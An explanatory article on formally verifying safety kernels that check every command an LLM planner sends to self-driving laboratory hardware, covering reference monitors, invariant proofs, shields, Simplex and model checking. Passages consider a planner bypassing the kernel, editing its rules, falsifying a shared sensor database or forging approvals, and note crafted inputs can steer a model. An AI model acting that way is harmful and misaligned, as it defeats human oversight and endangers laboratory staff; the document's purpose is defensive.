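# Formal verification of the safety kernel in AI-run laboratories

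## What is a safety kernel in an AI-run laboratory?

In an AI-run laboratory, which many chemists and materials scientists call a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The software that chooses the experiments is the planner, and it is increasingly a large language model. Its commands control heaters, pumps and robot arms, which can start a fire or break a flask if a command is wrong or comes at the wrong time. A safety kernel is a small component that every command must pass through before it reaches the hardware. The kernel can allow a command, refuse it, change it, or stop the equipment.

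Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program or a mathematical model of it meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers have long used it on railway signalling, processor chips and aircraft software. A safety kernel, the program that stands between a large language model and equipment such as a pump, is short enough to make such a proof feasible. Nobody knows how to prove that the language model itself will never issue a dangerous command.

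### From a proposal to a moving arm

Most designs divide the work among three layers. The planner proposes an experiment. An orchestration layer turns the proposal into device commands and tracks where the samples are and which machines are free. Controllers then drive the motors and heating elements.

*ARChemist* (Fakhruldeen, Pizzuto and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system of this kind at the University of Liverpool. A chemist submits a recipe, a text file that lists the materials, the stations a sample must visit, and what to do if a step succeeds or fails. The sample recipe dispenses 15 milligrams of table salt, then 2 millilitres of water, and ends early if the salt step fails. A workflow manager reads the recipe and assigns the sample to a station or a robot. A separate handler program for each device sends the command over ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source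 message layer for robots. The recipe can come from a person or a program, so a language model could submit recipes in the chemist's place without changes to the layers below.

The recipe format ensures that a command is well formed, but not that the chemistry is safe. If the table salt were replaced with sodium metal, which reacts violently with water, the file would still parse.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework paper from a group of mostly Chinese universities and institutes, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and illustrates it with a planner that orders a full dose of catalyst to be added at once so that the reaction finishes quickly. The device exists, the substance is the intended one, and the command is grammatically correct. But a simulation predicts that the temperature would shoot up to 300 °C because the reaction would give off heat faster than the reactor could remove it. Adding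 the same catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes keeps the reaction within bounds. The paper presents the case as a documented intervention but cites no incident record, so it is better read as an illustration. The chemistry is sound either way, since the rate at which a reagent is added can matter as much as the amount.

### An example bench

A small imaginary bench makes the problem easier to reason about. Its parts are ordinary, and ARChemist already combined robot arms, liquid dispensers and a hot plate. A glass vessel stands on a heater inside a ventilated enclosure. A dosing pump feeds a reagent into the vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat. A robot arm outside the enclosure reaches in through a motorised door to take samples.

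The planner has eight commands: heater on, heater off, start pump, stop pump, open door, close door, arm in, and arm out. All eight are always syntactically valid, but whether they are safe depends on the state of the bench when they arrive. "Close door" smashes something if the arm is inside, and "start pump" lets vapour into the room if the door is open. "Start pump" can also create a delayed hazard. If the vessel is cold, the reagent may build up without reacting, and a later "heater on", which is harmless by itself, makes it react all at once.

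Three rules cover most of this:

- The arm is inside only while the door is open.
- The pump runs only while the door is closed.
- The vessel never gets hotter than 80 °C.

Rules like these form a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The kernel must enforce them whatever the planner sends.

### Three conditions from 1972

The idea of a kernel comes from computer security. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, about computers shared by people with different security clearances. He proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data. He required that the system always invoke the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These three conditions apply almost unchanged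 to a laboratory.

The "always invoked" condition, also called complete mediation, means that every command to the hardware passes through the kernel. On the example bench, the pump may have a USB port, a maker's phone app and a front panel. If the planner's computer can reach the pump through any of them, it can bypass the kernel. ARChemist has two monitoring components that don't meet this condition. Its system monitor watches whether each robot and station is working and halts execution after a failure, and its alert manager applies rules written by the user. Neither inspects every command, because the handlers communicate with the devices directly. Fakhruldeen and colleagues meant these components to detect faults, which they can do, but they don't make up a reference monitor.

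Tamper-proof means that the planner cannot change the kernel or the data it reads. A language model that can run code on the computer where the kernel's rules are stored could edit them, by accident or otherwise. Sensor readings need the same protection. Many laboratory systems store equipment states in a shared database that several programs can update. If the kernel checks such a database to see whether a door is closed, and the planner can write to it, the planner could change the entry so that the kernel treats an open door as closed.

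The kernel must be small enough to prove correct. It can easily grow too large, because every convenience feature a laboratory adds to it is more code to verify.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the kernel's guarantee to hold. On the bench, it includes the kernel program, the processor that runs it, the switch that reports the door's position, the sensor on the arm, and the relay that cuts power to the pump. A stuck door switch breaks the guarantee even if the kernel has no bugs. The phone app can have bugs without breaking the guarantee, provided it has no path to the pump that avoids the kernel.

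### Could the planner check its own commands?

A separate kernel takes work to build, and someone has to write its rules. It would be easier to ask the planner whether its own command is safe. Several groups have measured how well current models make such judgments.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety, 133 of them with images, and more than 3,000 open-ended questions about written scenarios. In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas in a fume hood, with cardboard boxes stacked nearby, and the model must identify the most common hazard. Among 19 models, the highest scores were 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions and 67.85% on hazard identification, where the model has to come up with the dangers itself. These models are of the generation of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1,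 so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, tested a later generation of models and added a human baseline. They used a robot's own cameras to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models had to spot the unsafe factor, explain the hazard and write a plan, and in the most dangerous cases the right plan was to refuse. People scored 87.3 on the combined safety measure, while GPT-5.2 scored 53.7, the highest among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. GPT-5.2 got 76.4% on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. Across the models, scores dropped by an average of 32% from the multiple-choice questions to the recorded tasks, which suggests that a good score on a safety quiz is weak evidence that a model will write safe plans.

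*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is newer still, but it mostly tests general laboratory judgement, and only a small part concerns safety. Its 756 questions show a model photographs, spectra or instrument screens from real experiments and ask what is happening or what to do next. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. On a subset of 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, compared with averages of 45.9% for participants with PhDs and 31.0% for undergraduates. The gap between the best models and trained chemists is small on this test, and it may since have closed.

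A planner also has to act on what happened rather than on what it expected to happen. *Labference* (2026) measures this, but so far reports results for only one simulated task. An unlabelled sample sits on a balance, and the robot must add the one standard weight, out of 10, 20, 50 and 100 grams, that brings the reading to a target. It tested two robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. One chose the right weight in 20% of its 50 episodes and the other in 18%, slightly below the 25% expected from picking at random. In one failure, the balance read 170 grams and the target was 180, and the robot moved a weight onto the pan without difficulty but chose the 100-gram weight instead of the 10-gram one.

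A controller that ran on a GPT model did far better, getting the right weight in all ten trials and completing eight transfers. But it needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for some 50 seconds of movement. The simulator paused during this computation, but in a real laboratory a reaction would continue, and a half-hour delay could be too long if a vessel were overheating. *Labference* bears on the question only indirectly, because weighing doesn't test safety and ten trials are few.

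The scores will probably keep rising. Suppose a planner recognises 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, and its bench receives one command a minute, of which one in a hundred is dangerous. With these invented numbers, the bench would receive about 14 dangerous commands a day, and the planner would miss roughly one a week. The misses would also be correlated with the planner's own mistakes. If it ordered the single shot of catalyst because it had misjudged the heat of the reaction, it will probably approve the order for the same reason.

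Anderson's conditions support the same conclusion. A large language model is far too large to analyse completely, and a cleverly worded document in its input can change its behaviour, which is a kind of tampering. Laboratories fit interlocks even for people, who scored 87.3 on *LABSHIELD*.

A learned checker is still useful. It may flag a command that would combine two reagents that should never be mixed, even if nobody has written a rule about them. A kernel whose rules cover only doors and pumps would let that command through. It makes sense to have both, as long as the laboratory does not treat the learned checker's approval as a guarantee.

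### What a proof looks like

To enforce the bench's first two rules, the door and arm rule and the pump and door rule, a kernel needs to check only four of the eight commands and lets the other four through at any time.

| Command | The kernel permits it only if |
|---|---|
| open door | the pump is off |
| close door | the arm is outside |
| arm in | the door is open |
| start pump | the door is closed |

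Any proof about this kernel requires a model, which is a simplified mathematical description of the bench. In the simplest model, the door is open or closed, the arm is inside or outside, and the pump and heater are each on or off, giving 16 possible states. Each command immediately changes one of the four items.

The proof then uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The two rules together will serve:

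(arm inside ⇒ door open) and (pump on ⇒ door closed)

The arrow means "only if". At the start the door is closed, the arm is outside, and the pump and heater are off, so both halves hold. Now suppose both halves hold and consider each command. Opening the door could make only the second half false, and the kernel permits it only when the pump is off. Closing the door could make only the first half false, and the kernel permits it only when the arm is outside. The kernel permits "arm in" only when the door is open and "start pump" only when it is closed. Withdrawing the arm, stopping the pump and switching the heater cannot make either half false. Since the condition holds at the start and every permitted command preserves it, it holds after any number of commands.

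The argument holds for any planner, whether brilliant, broken or malicious, as long as its commands pass through the kernel.

A test gives evidence only about the sequence of commands the tester sends. With eight commands there are 8¹⁰ sequences of length ten, a little over a billion, and a laboratory that runs for a week will send far longer ones. The proof covers all of these sequences and can be done by checking each of the eight commands once.

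Failed proofs are also useful. Suppose the programmer forgets the check on "close door". A verification tool that explores the model will find the error without anyone having to guess the right test. It will return a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation: open door, arm in, close door.

The proof applies only to the model of the bench, which may differ from the real one. For example, a real door takes a few seconds to close. Suppose the planner sends "close door" while the arm is outside, and the kernel permits it. A second later, the planner sends "arm in". If the switch still reports "open" because the door has barely moved, the kernel permits that too, and the door closes on the arm. The proof is still correct, but only for a bench whose door moves instantly. The fix is to give the door a third state, "moving", allow the arm in only when the door is fully open and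 staying open, and then redo the proof. Tests on the real equipment remain necessary because they can reveal a slow door that nobody thought to put in the model.

To enforce the temperature rule, the kernel has to keep reading the thermometer and cut the heater in time. A table of permissions is not enough, because a vessel at 20 °C passes any check when the heater is turned on and may then heat for an hour. When the kernel must cut the heater depends on how much heat the glass holds and how fast the reaction runs, and an on-or-off model includes neither.

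### Where Safe-SDL puts its kernel

*Safe-SDL* is the most explicit attempt so far to give an AI-run laboratory a safety kernel, which it defines as "a trusted computing base responsible for all safety-critical decisions". Its architecture has three layers. The top layer is the planner, which runs in the cloud. The middle layer handles orchestration and safety, and contains the kernel. The bottom layer handles physical execution, with ROS programs on local machines driving the devices.

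The kernel tests each proposed command on a digital twin, a running simulation of the laboratory. It then checks the simulated run against an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system is meant to work. In a laboratory, this domain is a list of inequalities on the state of the equipment, such as pressure in a vessel at or below 80% of its rated bursting pressure, or oxygen below 50 parts per million during work in an inert atmosphere. The kernel authorises the command only if the simulated run stays within these limits. A transaction protocol fixes the order of these steps. A final filter corrects the control signals using barrier functions, which are mathematical functions that stay non-negative while the system is in its safe region.

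The paper is inconsistent about where that last filter runs. Its architecture diagram places barrier functions in the middle layer with the kernel, but its text places them in the execution layer, on dedicated hardware independent of the software above. The difference matters for the trusted computing base. If the kernel's computer fails, a filter inside the kernel fails too, but one on its own hardware might still hold the vessel below its limit.

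The digital twin is a bigger difficulty. For risky operations the paper calls for detailed physical simulation, including fluid dynamics and reaction kinetics. If the kernel authorises commands based on the simulation's results, the guarantee depends on the simulation being right, so the simulation belongs to the trusted computing base. It is hard for such software to meet Anderson's third condition. One solution would be for the kernel to enforce hard limits that are sufficient without the twin, and to use the twin only to refuse additional commands. An error in the simulation could then block an experiment without weakening the guarantee. For an exothermic reaction, though, limits that are safe without any prediction may be so tight that chemists would not accept them.

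Safe-SDL calls its kernel and its barrier-function components "amenable to formal verification", but it contains no machine-checked proof and reports no run of a verification tool on any part of the framework. Verification could start from the paper's inequalities, its equations for the barrier functions, and its state diagram of the transaction protocol, which a tool could explore once somebody had translated it. Some of the paper's wording implies that verification has already been done. The abstract refers to "mathematically verified boundaries", and the text twice describes "the verified Safety Kernel" as a foundation for the rest. Its example of verification in practice is Safe-ROS, a different group's architecture for autonomous robots. A note at the end leaves deployment results and "expanded safety verification protocols" to future versions.

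## What can a kernel guarantee about a planner that nobody has verified?

The proof for the example bench went through eight commands without mentioning the planner. The same reasoning works for any laboratory whose rules follow from an invariant, and it is the main argument for building a kernel. It has five premises:

1. Start: the invariant holds when the kernel takes control.
2. Complete mediation: every command to the hardware passes through the kernel.
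3. Preservation: if the invariant holds and the kernel permits a command, the invariant still holds after the hardware has carried the command out.
4. No outside changes: nothing except a command can make the invariant false.
5. Accurate readings: the state on which the kernel bases its decision is the real state of the equipment.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that a statement holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. The invariant holds before the first command, by the start premise. Suppose it holds after n commands and the planner sends another. Complete mediation ensures that this command goes to the kernel. If the kernel refuses it, nothing moves. If the kernel permits it, the invariant still holds in the model by preservation, and it also holds on the real bench because the readings are accurate. Nothing else disturbs the invariant before the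 next command. It therefore holds after n + 1 commands, and so after any number.

The planner's only part in this is to choose the next command, and preservation covers every choice.

A verification tool can check preservation because it is a statement about a model, but the other four premises are claims about wiring, sensors and people. The start premise fails if the kernel restarts after a power cut and wrongly assumes that the arm is outside. The premise about outside changes fails if a student pulls the door open by hand while the pump is running. If a neural network reads the door's position from a camera image, the accuracy premise again depends on a learned component.

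Designers of security kernels assume that a malicious adversary wrote all the software outside the kernel. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked which properties other than security a kernel could guarantee in the same way. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's main condition as a formula:

∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

Here op is the set of all operations, inside or outside the kernel, op\* is the set of all sequences of them, and P is the safety condition. The formula means that P holds after every sequence, including those that no sensible planner would send. Rushby's other condition is that the kernel controls every variable in P. The bench's kernel controls the door, the arm and the pump through their motors. It does not control the vessel's temperature in this way, so this argument is not enough to guarantee the 80 °C rule.

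### A worked example from traffic lights

Traffic lights make a good comparison with laboratory interlocks, because the rules are short and the software around them is not. The source code of a controller can exceed 10 megabytes. Ammann's kernel has seven operations, such as turning a light green, and it stores the colour of each light and the time of its last change. It maintains four conditions:

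- Of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light.
- A light leaves red only after a set clearance time on the conflicting directions.
- A yellow light stays yellow for a set time before it changes.
- After an error, the lights flash for a minimum period before normal operation can resume.

To prove a condition, Ammann looks for the operations that could break it and examines what the kernel checks before each one. For example, only two operations can take a light out of red during normal running, and both check the clearance time. The proofs are informal sketches, not machine-checked, but working through them showed that the table of conflicting directions must never list a direction as conflicting with itself, or that light would stay red for ever. The proofs concern the specification, so they don't cover an error in the printed program, which swaps the definitions of two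 data types and would not compile.

Ammann considered a minimum duration for green lights but left that rule out of the kernel. A short green light is inconvenient but not dangerous, and an ambulance may need one. Designers of a laboratory kernel face the same choice with a rule such as a minimum stirring time, which may protect an experiment's yield without protecting anyone's health.

Traffic lights have a separate hardware unit that forces them to flash if it detects conflicting signals or a gap of less than 2.6 seconds between them. Ammann keeps this unit and explains what the kernel adds. If engineers require a six-second gap at one junction, a five-second gap would pass the hardware check, but the kernel applies the local setting and would reject it. The hardware unit also catches short circuits, which are outside the kernel's control. A laboratory could pair a thermal cut-out on the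 hot plate with a kernel that takes into account which solvent is in the vessel.

Software outside Ammann's kernel can report an error at any time. If it kept doing so, the lights would flash forever and nobody would get a green light, even though all four conditions would hold.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, 1985) precisely defines the two kinds of requirement involved here. It treats a run of a system as a possibly endless sequence of states, and a property as a condition that each run either meets or breaks.

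A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a specific point, and nothing later in the run can undo it. "The pump never runs while the door is open" is a safety property, because it is violated as soon as the pump runs with the door open. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "The arm eventually returns the sample to the rack." No finite run can violate this property, because the arm could still return the sample later.

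In symbols, with P for the set of acceptable runs, α for a finite beginning and β for a continuation:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if every α has some β such that αβ is in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "the arm stays in the enclosure until it has picked up the vial, and it does pick it up" combines the safety property that the arm must not leave the enclosure before it has picked up the vial with the liveness property that it must eventually pick up the vial.

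"Safety" has a technical meaning here that does not always match the everyday one. "Somebody eventually neutralises the spilled acid" is a liveness property, although people may get hurt if it fails. Adding a time limit, as in "Somebody neutralises the spilled acid within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a violation can be observed once ten minutes have passed.

The induction argument proves an invariant, and every invariant is a safety property. A kernel that refuses every command would pass the proof for the bench's door and arm rules. The designer has to check separately whether the laboratory can still do any chemistry.

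### What a kernel can enforce by refusing

A proof covers all possible runs in advance, while a running kernel can use only the run so far. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that observes a program step by step, and halts it when the next step would break the policy, can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must decide from a finite beginning, so if it never halts an acceptable run, it can halt only when every continuation would be unacceptable. A safety property is a policy whose every violation can be detected in this way.

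A monitor that works by halting programs cannot enforce every safety property. A limit on how long a program may wait for a resource is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (David Basin and colleagues, 2013) generalizes this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. In a laboratory, the kernel can block the commands "open door" and "start pump", but it can only observe the passing of time, the heat from a reaction, or a hand on the door. The kernel can therefore enforce a rule by refusing commands only if it can block the step that would break the rule, or block an earlier step in time to prevent the violation.

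*Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, studies monitors that can suppress an action, insert a new one, or both. Such a monitor can enforce some properties that are not safety properties by holding back a program's actions until they form an acceptable sequence, then releasing them together. For example, a payment system could hold back a transfer until the matching receipt exists.

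Holding back commands works less well with physical equipment. Suppose the arm must put down every vial it picks up, and the kernel enforces this by holding the "pick up" command until "put down" arrives. If the planner needs to weigh the vial or view it through a camera before choosing where to put it, it will never get the information it needs to send "put down".

Insertion is more useful in a laboratory. If the planner sends "open door" while the pump is running, the kernel could insert "stop pump" first and then open the door. Every inserted command must also preserve the invariant. The insertion may spoil the experiment, because stopping the pump early leaves less reagent in the vessel than the planner ordered. The kernel should at least report the change, or the planner will interpret the results as if the full dose had been delivered.

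### What two real machines required

Rushby concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not. It gives no such guarantee about faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something necessary. A kernel influences the software above it mainly by withholding facilities. If the pump can be started only through the kernel, the kernel can prevent a start, but withholding facilities cannot make a planner switch the heater off.

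How much this matters depends on the rules that real equipment needs. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika collected such rules from two machines in the 1990s. One was an experimental brain surgery device that used six superconducting magnets to steer a small magnetic pellet through a patient's brain while X-ray cameras tracked it. The other was the University of Virginia's two-megawatt research reactor. They found 42 safety policies for the device and, in a preliminary count, 43 for the reactor.

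Some of the surgical policies only block commands. A magnet's requested current must lie between −100 and +100 amperes, and an X-ray source must stay off for at least 0.2 seconds before it is turned on again. Others require action. The currents must go to zero if the pellet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second or if the cameras lose it while it is moving.

The reactor has even more policies of the second sort. Knight and Wika print eight of its policies as examples, and six of them require the system to do something. Five require it to "scram", or drop the control rods into the core to stop the reaction, under certain conditions, such as when the coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres a minute. The sixth requires it to adjust the regulating rod at least once a second. A kernel that could only refuse commands would enforce none of these six. Laboratory equipment that generates heat is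 more like the reactor than the traffic light in this respect.

Although the machines were very different, Knight and Wika sorted the policies of both into the same twelve classes. They planned a prototype kernel for only the six classes nearest to the devices, because enforcing the others would have added cost and made the kernel harder to check, for less benefit. For a laboratory, this suggests that rules about heaters and valves belong in the kernel before rules about what appears on an operator's screen.

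Wika and Knight report in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994) that work on the surgical device taught them to expect a large amount of potentially unreliable software alongside any kernel. They therefore changed their kernel's design so that it could run among application and system programs of unknown quality. In a laboratory, such programs include the drivers that instrument makers supply.

They also wanted to avoid writing each kernel by hand, so they used a translator that produces one from a list of parameters. Wika's 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, took this further with a special language for the policies, from which a program generates the kernel's source code. Wika found it feasible to enforce a significant set of policies directly related to device operation, even when certain components failed. For verification, Wika claimed only that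 several analysis and testing techniques are feasible. The translator needs checking as well, because an error in it could put the same fault into every kernel it produces.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

A traffic light has a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can stay without causing harm. Ammann's kernel can switch the light to flashing at any moment, from any other state, and drivers know what to do. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state. Laboratory equipment falls somewhere between the two, and whether it has a safe state can change during a single experiment.

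Suppose the kernel detects a fault and freezes everything while the arm on the example bench is inside the enclosure, holding an open vial of volatile solvent. The door is open, as it must be while the arm is inside, and the pump is off. Both door rules hold, but solvent vapour drifts into the room until somebody notices.

A reaction vessel is worse, because the reaction continues after the commands stop. Suppose the contents need 800 joules to warm by 1 °C, and each mole of reagent releases 100 kilojoules as it reacts. If 0.2 moles of unreacted reagent have built up, they can release 20 kilojoules, enough to warm the contents by 25 °C if no heat escapes. A vessel at 60 °C would then reach 85 °C even with the heater and pump off. An emergency stop that also cut power to a stirrer or cooling pump could make this worse.

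With these invented numbers, the kernel could no longer enforce the 80 °C limit once the unreacted amount passed 0.16 moles. No instrument on the bench measures this amount. The kernel could instead treat all the added reagent as unreacted and cap the total dose at 0.16 moles, provided that it also keeps the heater from taking the vessel above 60 °C. This would require no model of the reaction rate, but it would block many longer experiments in which most of the reagent would have reacted harmlessly during the run.

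*Safe-SDL* uses a database technique called rollback, which undoes the work of a failed operation. If any phase of its transaction protocol fails, the operation enters an "aborted" state and is rolled back. Software can undo a robot reservation or an inventory entry this way, but it can't take a catalyst out of a solution. Once the physical phase has begun, rollback requires a new physical procedure that reaches a safe state, and somebody has to design that procedure for each operation.

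A kernel therefore needs more than a stop button to guarantee a safe state. It needs a set of resting states, in which the equipment can wait without further commands until a person arrives. For every state it allows, it also needs a recovery procedure and evidence that the procedure will finish before any harm is done. The procedure needs resources, such as coolant, backup power and an empty slot in the rack for the vial, and a path to the hardware that the planner cannot block.

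The kernel also has to cope with its own failure. A watchdog timer, a hardware clock that triggers unless a program keeps resetting it, can start the recovery if the kernel hangs. The order of the program's steps matters too. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, described a reactor protection program that checks a list of measurements and marks each one that is out of range. If the program stalls halfway, the rest of the list stays marked as normal. The safer version starts with every measurement marked as out of range and clears each one only after checking it, so a stall causes an unnecessary shutdown.

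Meeting these needs requires a stronger invariant. Let R be the set of states from which the recovery procedure reaches a resting state without breaking a rule. The invariant is now that the equipment is in R, and the kernel preserves it by permitting a command only if every state that could result lies in R. The induction works as before. On the bench, the kernel would block the arm from picking up the vial unless a slot in the rack is free, even though picking it up breaks no rule.

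### A trusted controller in reserve

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a control system built around a set like R. It has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple verified controller, and a switch that selects which of the two drives the equipment. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which backs up its main flight controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

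Suppose the bench gets a cooling jacket, and the simple controller does only three things: it stops the pump, turns the heater off and opens the cooling valve. In each control cycle, the system would go through these steps:

1. The planner sends a command, such as "start pump".
2. The switch works out the worst state that the vessel could be in by the end of the cycle if it lets the command through.
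3. If the simple controller could still keep the vessel below 80 °C from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and cools the vessel.
5. The planner gets control back once the vessel is well inside the recoverable region.

The proof has to cover the simple controller, the switch, and the calculation of the region from which recovery is possible, but not the planner. The region must allow for delays, because the vessel keeps warming while the sensor responds and the cooling valve opens. If the switch acted only when the thermometer read 80 °C, it would act too late.

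The drawback is that the simple controller will interrupt some reactions that would have gone well, and those experiments are lost. This will happen often with a weak cooling jacket, because the recoverable region is small. A stronger jacket gives the planner more freedom, so it is one of the few safety measures that might also appeal to chemists who want to work quickly.

### Working out the permitted actions in advance

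Simplex relies on an engineer to design the fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) proposes computing the protection instead. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to produce a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. A shield is a component that keeps the policy from taking unsafe actions during and after training.

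To build a kernel, somebody writes down the safety rule and a simplified model of the equipment with a finite number of states. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the planner chooses an action and the environment replies with the worst outcome the model allows. The program starts with the set of all states that break no rule. It removes every state from which the environment can force the system out of this set, whatever the planner does, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. From any remaining state, at least one action is sure to keep the system within the set.

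A small example shows why the repetition is necessary. A vessel holds 10 units of liquid, and a pump adds one unit a second and keeps turning for two seconds after a stop command. In the first round, the program removes the states with 10 units in the vessel and the pump still turning, because the vessel would overflow in the next second. In the second round, it removes the state with 9 units and no stop command yet sent, because even an immediate stop command would leave the pump turning for a second after the vessel was full. The program keeps the state with 8 units, because a stop command sent then leaves exactly 10 units in the vessel. The shield therefore has to stop the pump at 8 units. A kernel that only checked whether there was room for one more unit would keep the pump running at 9, and the vessel would overflow.

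While the system runs, the shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions or replace the policy's chosen action if it is unsafe. A shield could restrict the commands a language model sends to a pump in the same way.

A wrong model undermines a shield just as the slow door undermined the bench's proof. If the real pump turns for three seconds after the stop command, the shield acts one second too late. Each piece of equipment also multiplies the number of states, so a shield for a whole laboratory may be too large to compute. A system that can avoid violations indefinitely may still have no safe resting state. For example, a vessel that stays cool only while coolant flows counts as safe in a model where the coolant never runs out. If staff want to leave the laboratory at night, the model would have to include the coolant tank.

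### Which laboratory rules a kernel can enforce

Before anyone can prove that a kernel enforces a rule, they have to write the rule in a formal language. Many laboratory rules can be written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Metric temporal logic adds numerical time limits, so that ◇≤60 means "within 60 seconds".

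A kernel cannot check a limit on failure probability, such as "less than one release of toxic vapour per million hours", because the limit describes all the runs a system might have, and no single run meets or breaks it. Testing is little help with very low rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that, without prior evidence of quality, a tester needs about n hours without a failure to have an even chance of another n. For a million hours, that means about 114 years of testing. A proof of the kernel's logic does not establish the failure rate either, because relays and sensors wear out, and their failure rates have to come from measurements.

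In the table, "by refusal" means that the kernel only has to block commands. Every "yes" assumes the five premises of the induction.

| Requirement | Example | Formal language | Can a kernel enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | The pump runs only while the door is closed | An invariant: □(pump on ⇒ door closed) | Yes, by refusal |
| Order of steps | The needle enters a new bottle only after a rinse | Temporal logic, or a finite-state machine that records the steps so far | Yes, by refusal, but refusal cannot make the rinse happen |
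| Deadline | Cooling starts within 60 seconds of an alarm | Metric temporal logic: □(alarm ⇒ ◇≤60 cooling) | Only if the kernel can start the cooling itself and the hardware responds in time |
| Temperature limit | The vessel stays at or below 80 °C | Inequalities, with differential equations for the heat | Only if the kernel acts early enough, which requires a proven bound on the heating |
| Incompatible materials | No vessel ever contains both an acid and a cyanide salt | First-order logic, which can make statements about every vessel and every substance | Yes, by refusal, if the inventory and the list of incompatible pairs are correct |
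| Authorization | Toxic gas flows only after a named chemist approves | An access-control policy, or temporal logic with names of people | Yes, by refusal, if the planner cannot forge the approval |
| Failure probability | Less than one toxic release per million hours | Probabilistic temporal logic over a model with failure rates | No; engineers have to estimate it from the design and from failure data |

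## Can interlocks and command checks be tested in every possible state?

Model checking can test interlocks and command checks in every possible state of a model of the laboratory. For rules about doors, arms and pumps, a computer can often do this in seconds. An engineer describes the equipment and the kernel as a set of states with steps between them, writes down a rule, and runs a program that examines every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the rule, the program prints a counterexample.

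### How the search works

A model of this kind consists of variables, their starting values, and transitions, which change those values. On the example bench, the variables are the door, the arm, the pump and the heater. Each transition is a command together with the kernel's condition for permitting it.

The simplest search works through a list:

1. Put the starting state on the list (door closed, arm outside, pump and heater off).
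2. Take a state that the program has not yet examined and apply every permitted command to it.
3. Check each resulting state against the rules and add it to the list if it is new.
4. Stop when every state on the list has been examined.

The bench's four variables have 16 combinations, but the search stops after eight states because the kernel makes the rest unreachable. For example, no permitted sequence of commands leads to an open door with the pump running. If the program also records how it reached each state, it can trace a violation back to the start. This counterexample is as short as possible if the program examines the oldest states on its list first.

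This is enough for invariants, but for rules about the order of events, engineers write formulas in temporal logic. "Whenever the arm is inside, it eventually comes out" becomes □(arm inside ⇒ ◇ arm outside). A model checker will reject this formula for the bench, because the planner could leave the arm inside and switch the heater on and off forever. The counterexample is a path that ends in a loop, since no finite run can violate a liveness property such as this one. The engineer can assume that the planner will eventually send "arm out", or let the kernel withdraw the arm.

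Some temporal logics can also express that something always remains possible. In computation tree logic, AG EF (pump on) means that from every reachable state, some sequence of commands leads to the pump running. The bench's kernel satisfies this property because the planner can always withdraw the arm, close the door and start the pump, whereas a kernel that refused every command would not.

### Two commands at once

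The induction proof for the bench treated the kernel's check and the movement of the hardware as a single step. In a real laboratory, time passes between them, and another command may arrive in the meantime. *Safe-SDL* addresses this with its transaction protocol, CRUTD, named after the initials of its main phases:

- **Create:** the planner requests a change, and the system logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
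- **Read:** the system locks the equipment involved, so that no other request can use it, and records the sensor readings.
- **Undergo simulation:** the digital twin runs through the whole change, including the states along the way.
- **Test:** the kernel checks the simulated run against the laboratory's limits.
- **Do:** the hardware carries out the command, and the system aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
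- **Confirm:** the system compares the result with the target and releases the locks.

A small model of the bench shows what the lock is for. Leave out the simulation and keep two steps for each command: the kernel checks it, and later the hardware carries it out. The door is open and the arm is outside. Two programs, perhaps running different experiments, send "close door" and "arm in" at about the same time. Without a lock, a model checker finds this trace:

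| Step | Event | Door | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both commands arrive | open | outside |
| 1 | The kernel approves "close door", because the arm is outside | open | outside |
| 2 | The kernel approves "arm in", because the door is open | open | outside |
| 3 | The arm moves in | open | inside |
| 4 | The door closes on the arm | closed | inside |

Both checks were correct when the kernel made them. Each check comes before its own movement, so the two checks and two movements can happen in six orders. In four, the kernel makes both checks before anything moves, and the arm and door collide. In the other two, one command finishes before the kernel checks the other, so the kernel refuses the second. A tester who always waits for one command to finish before sending the next will see only the two harmless orders.

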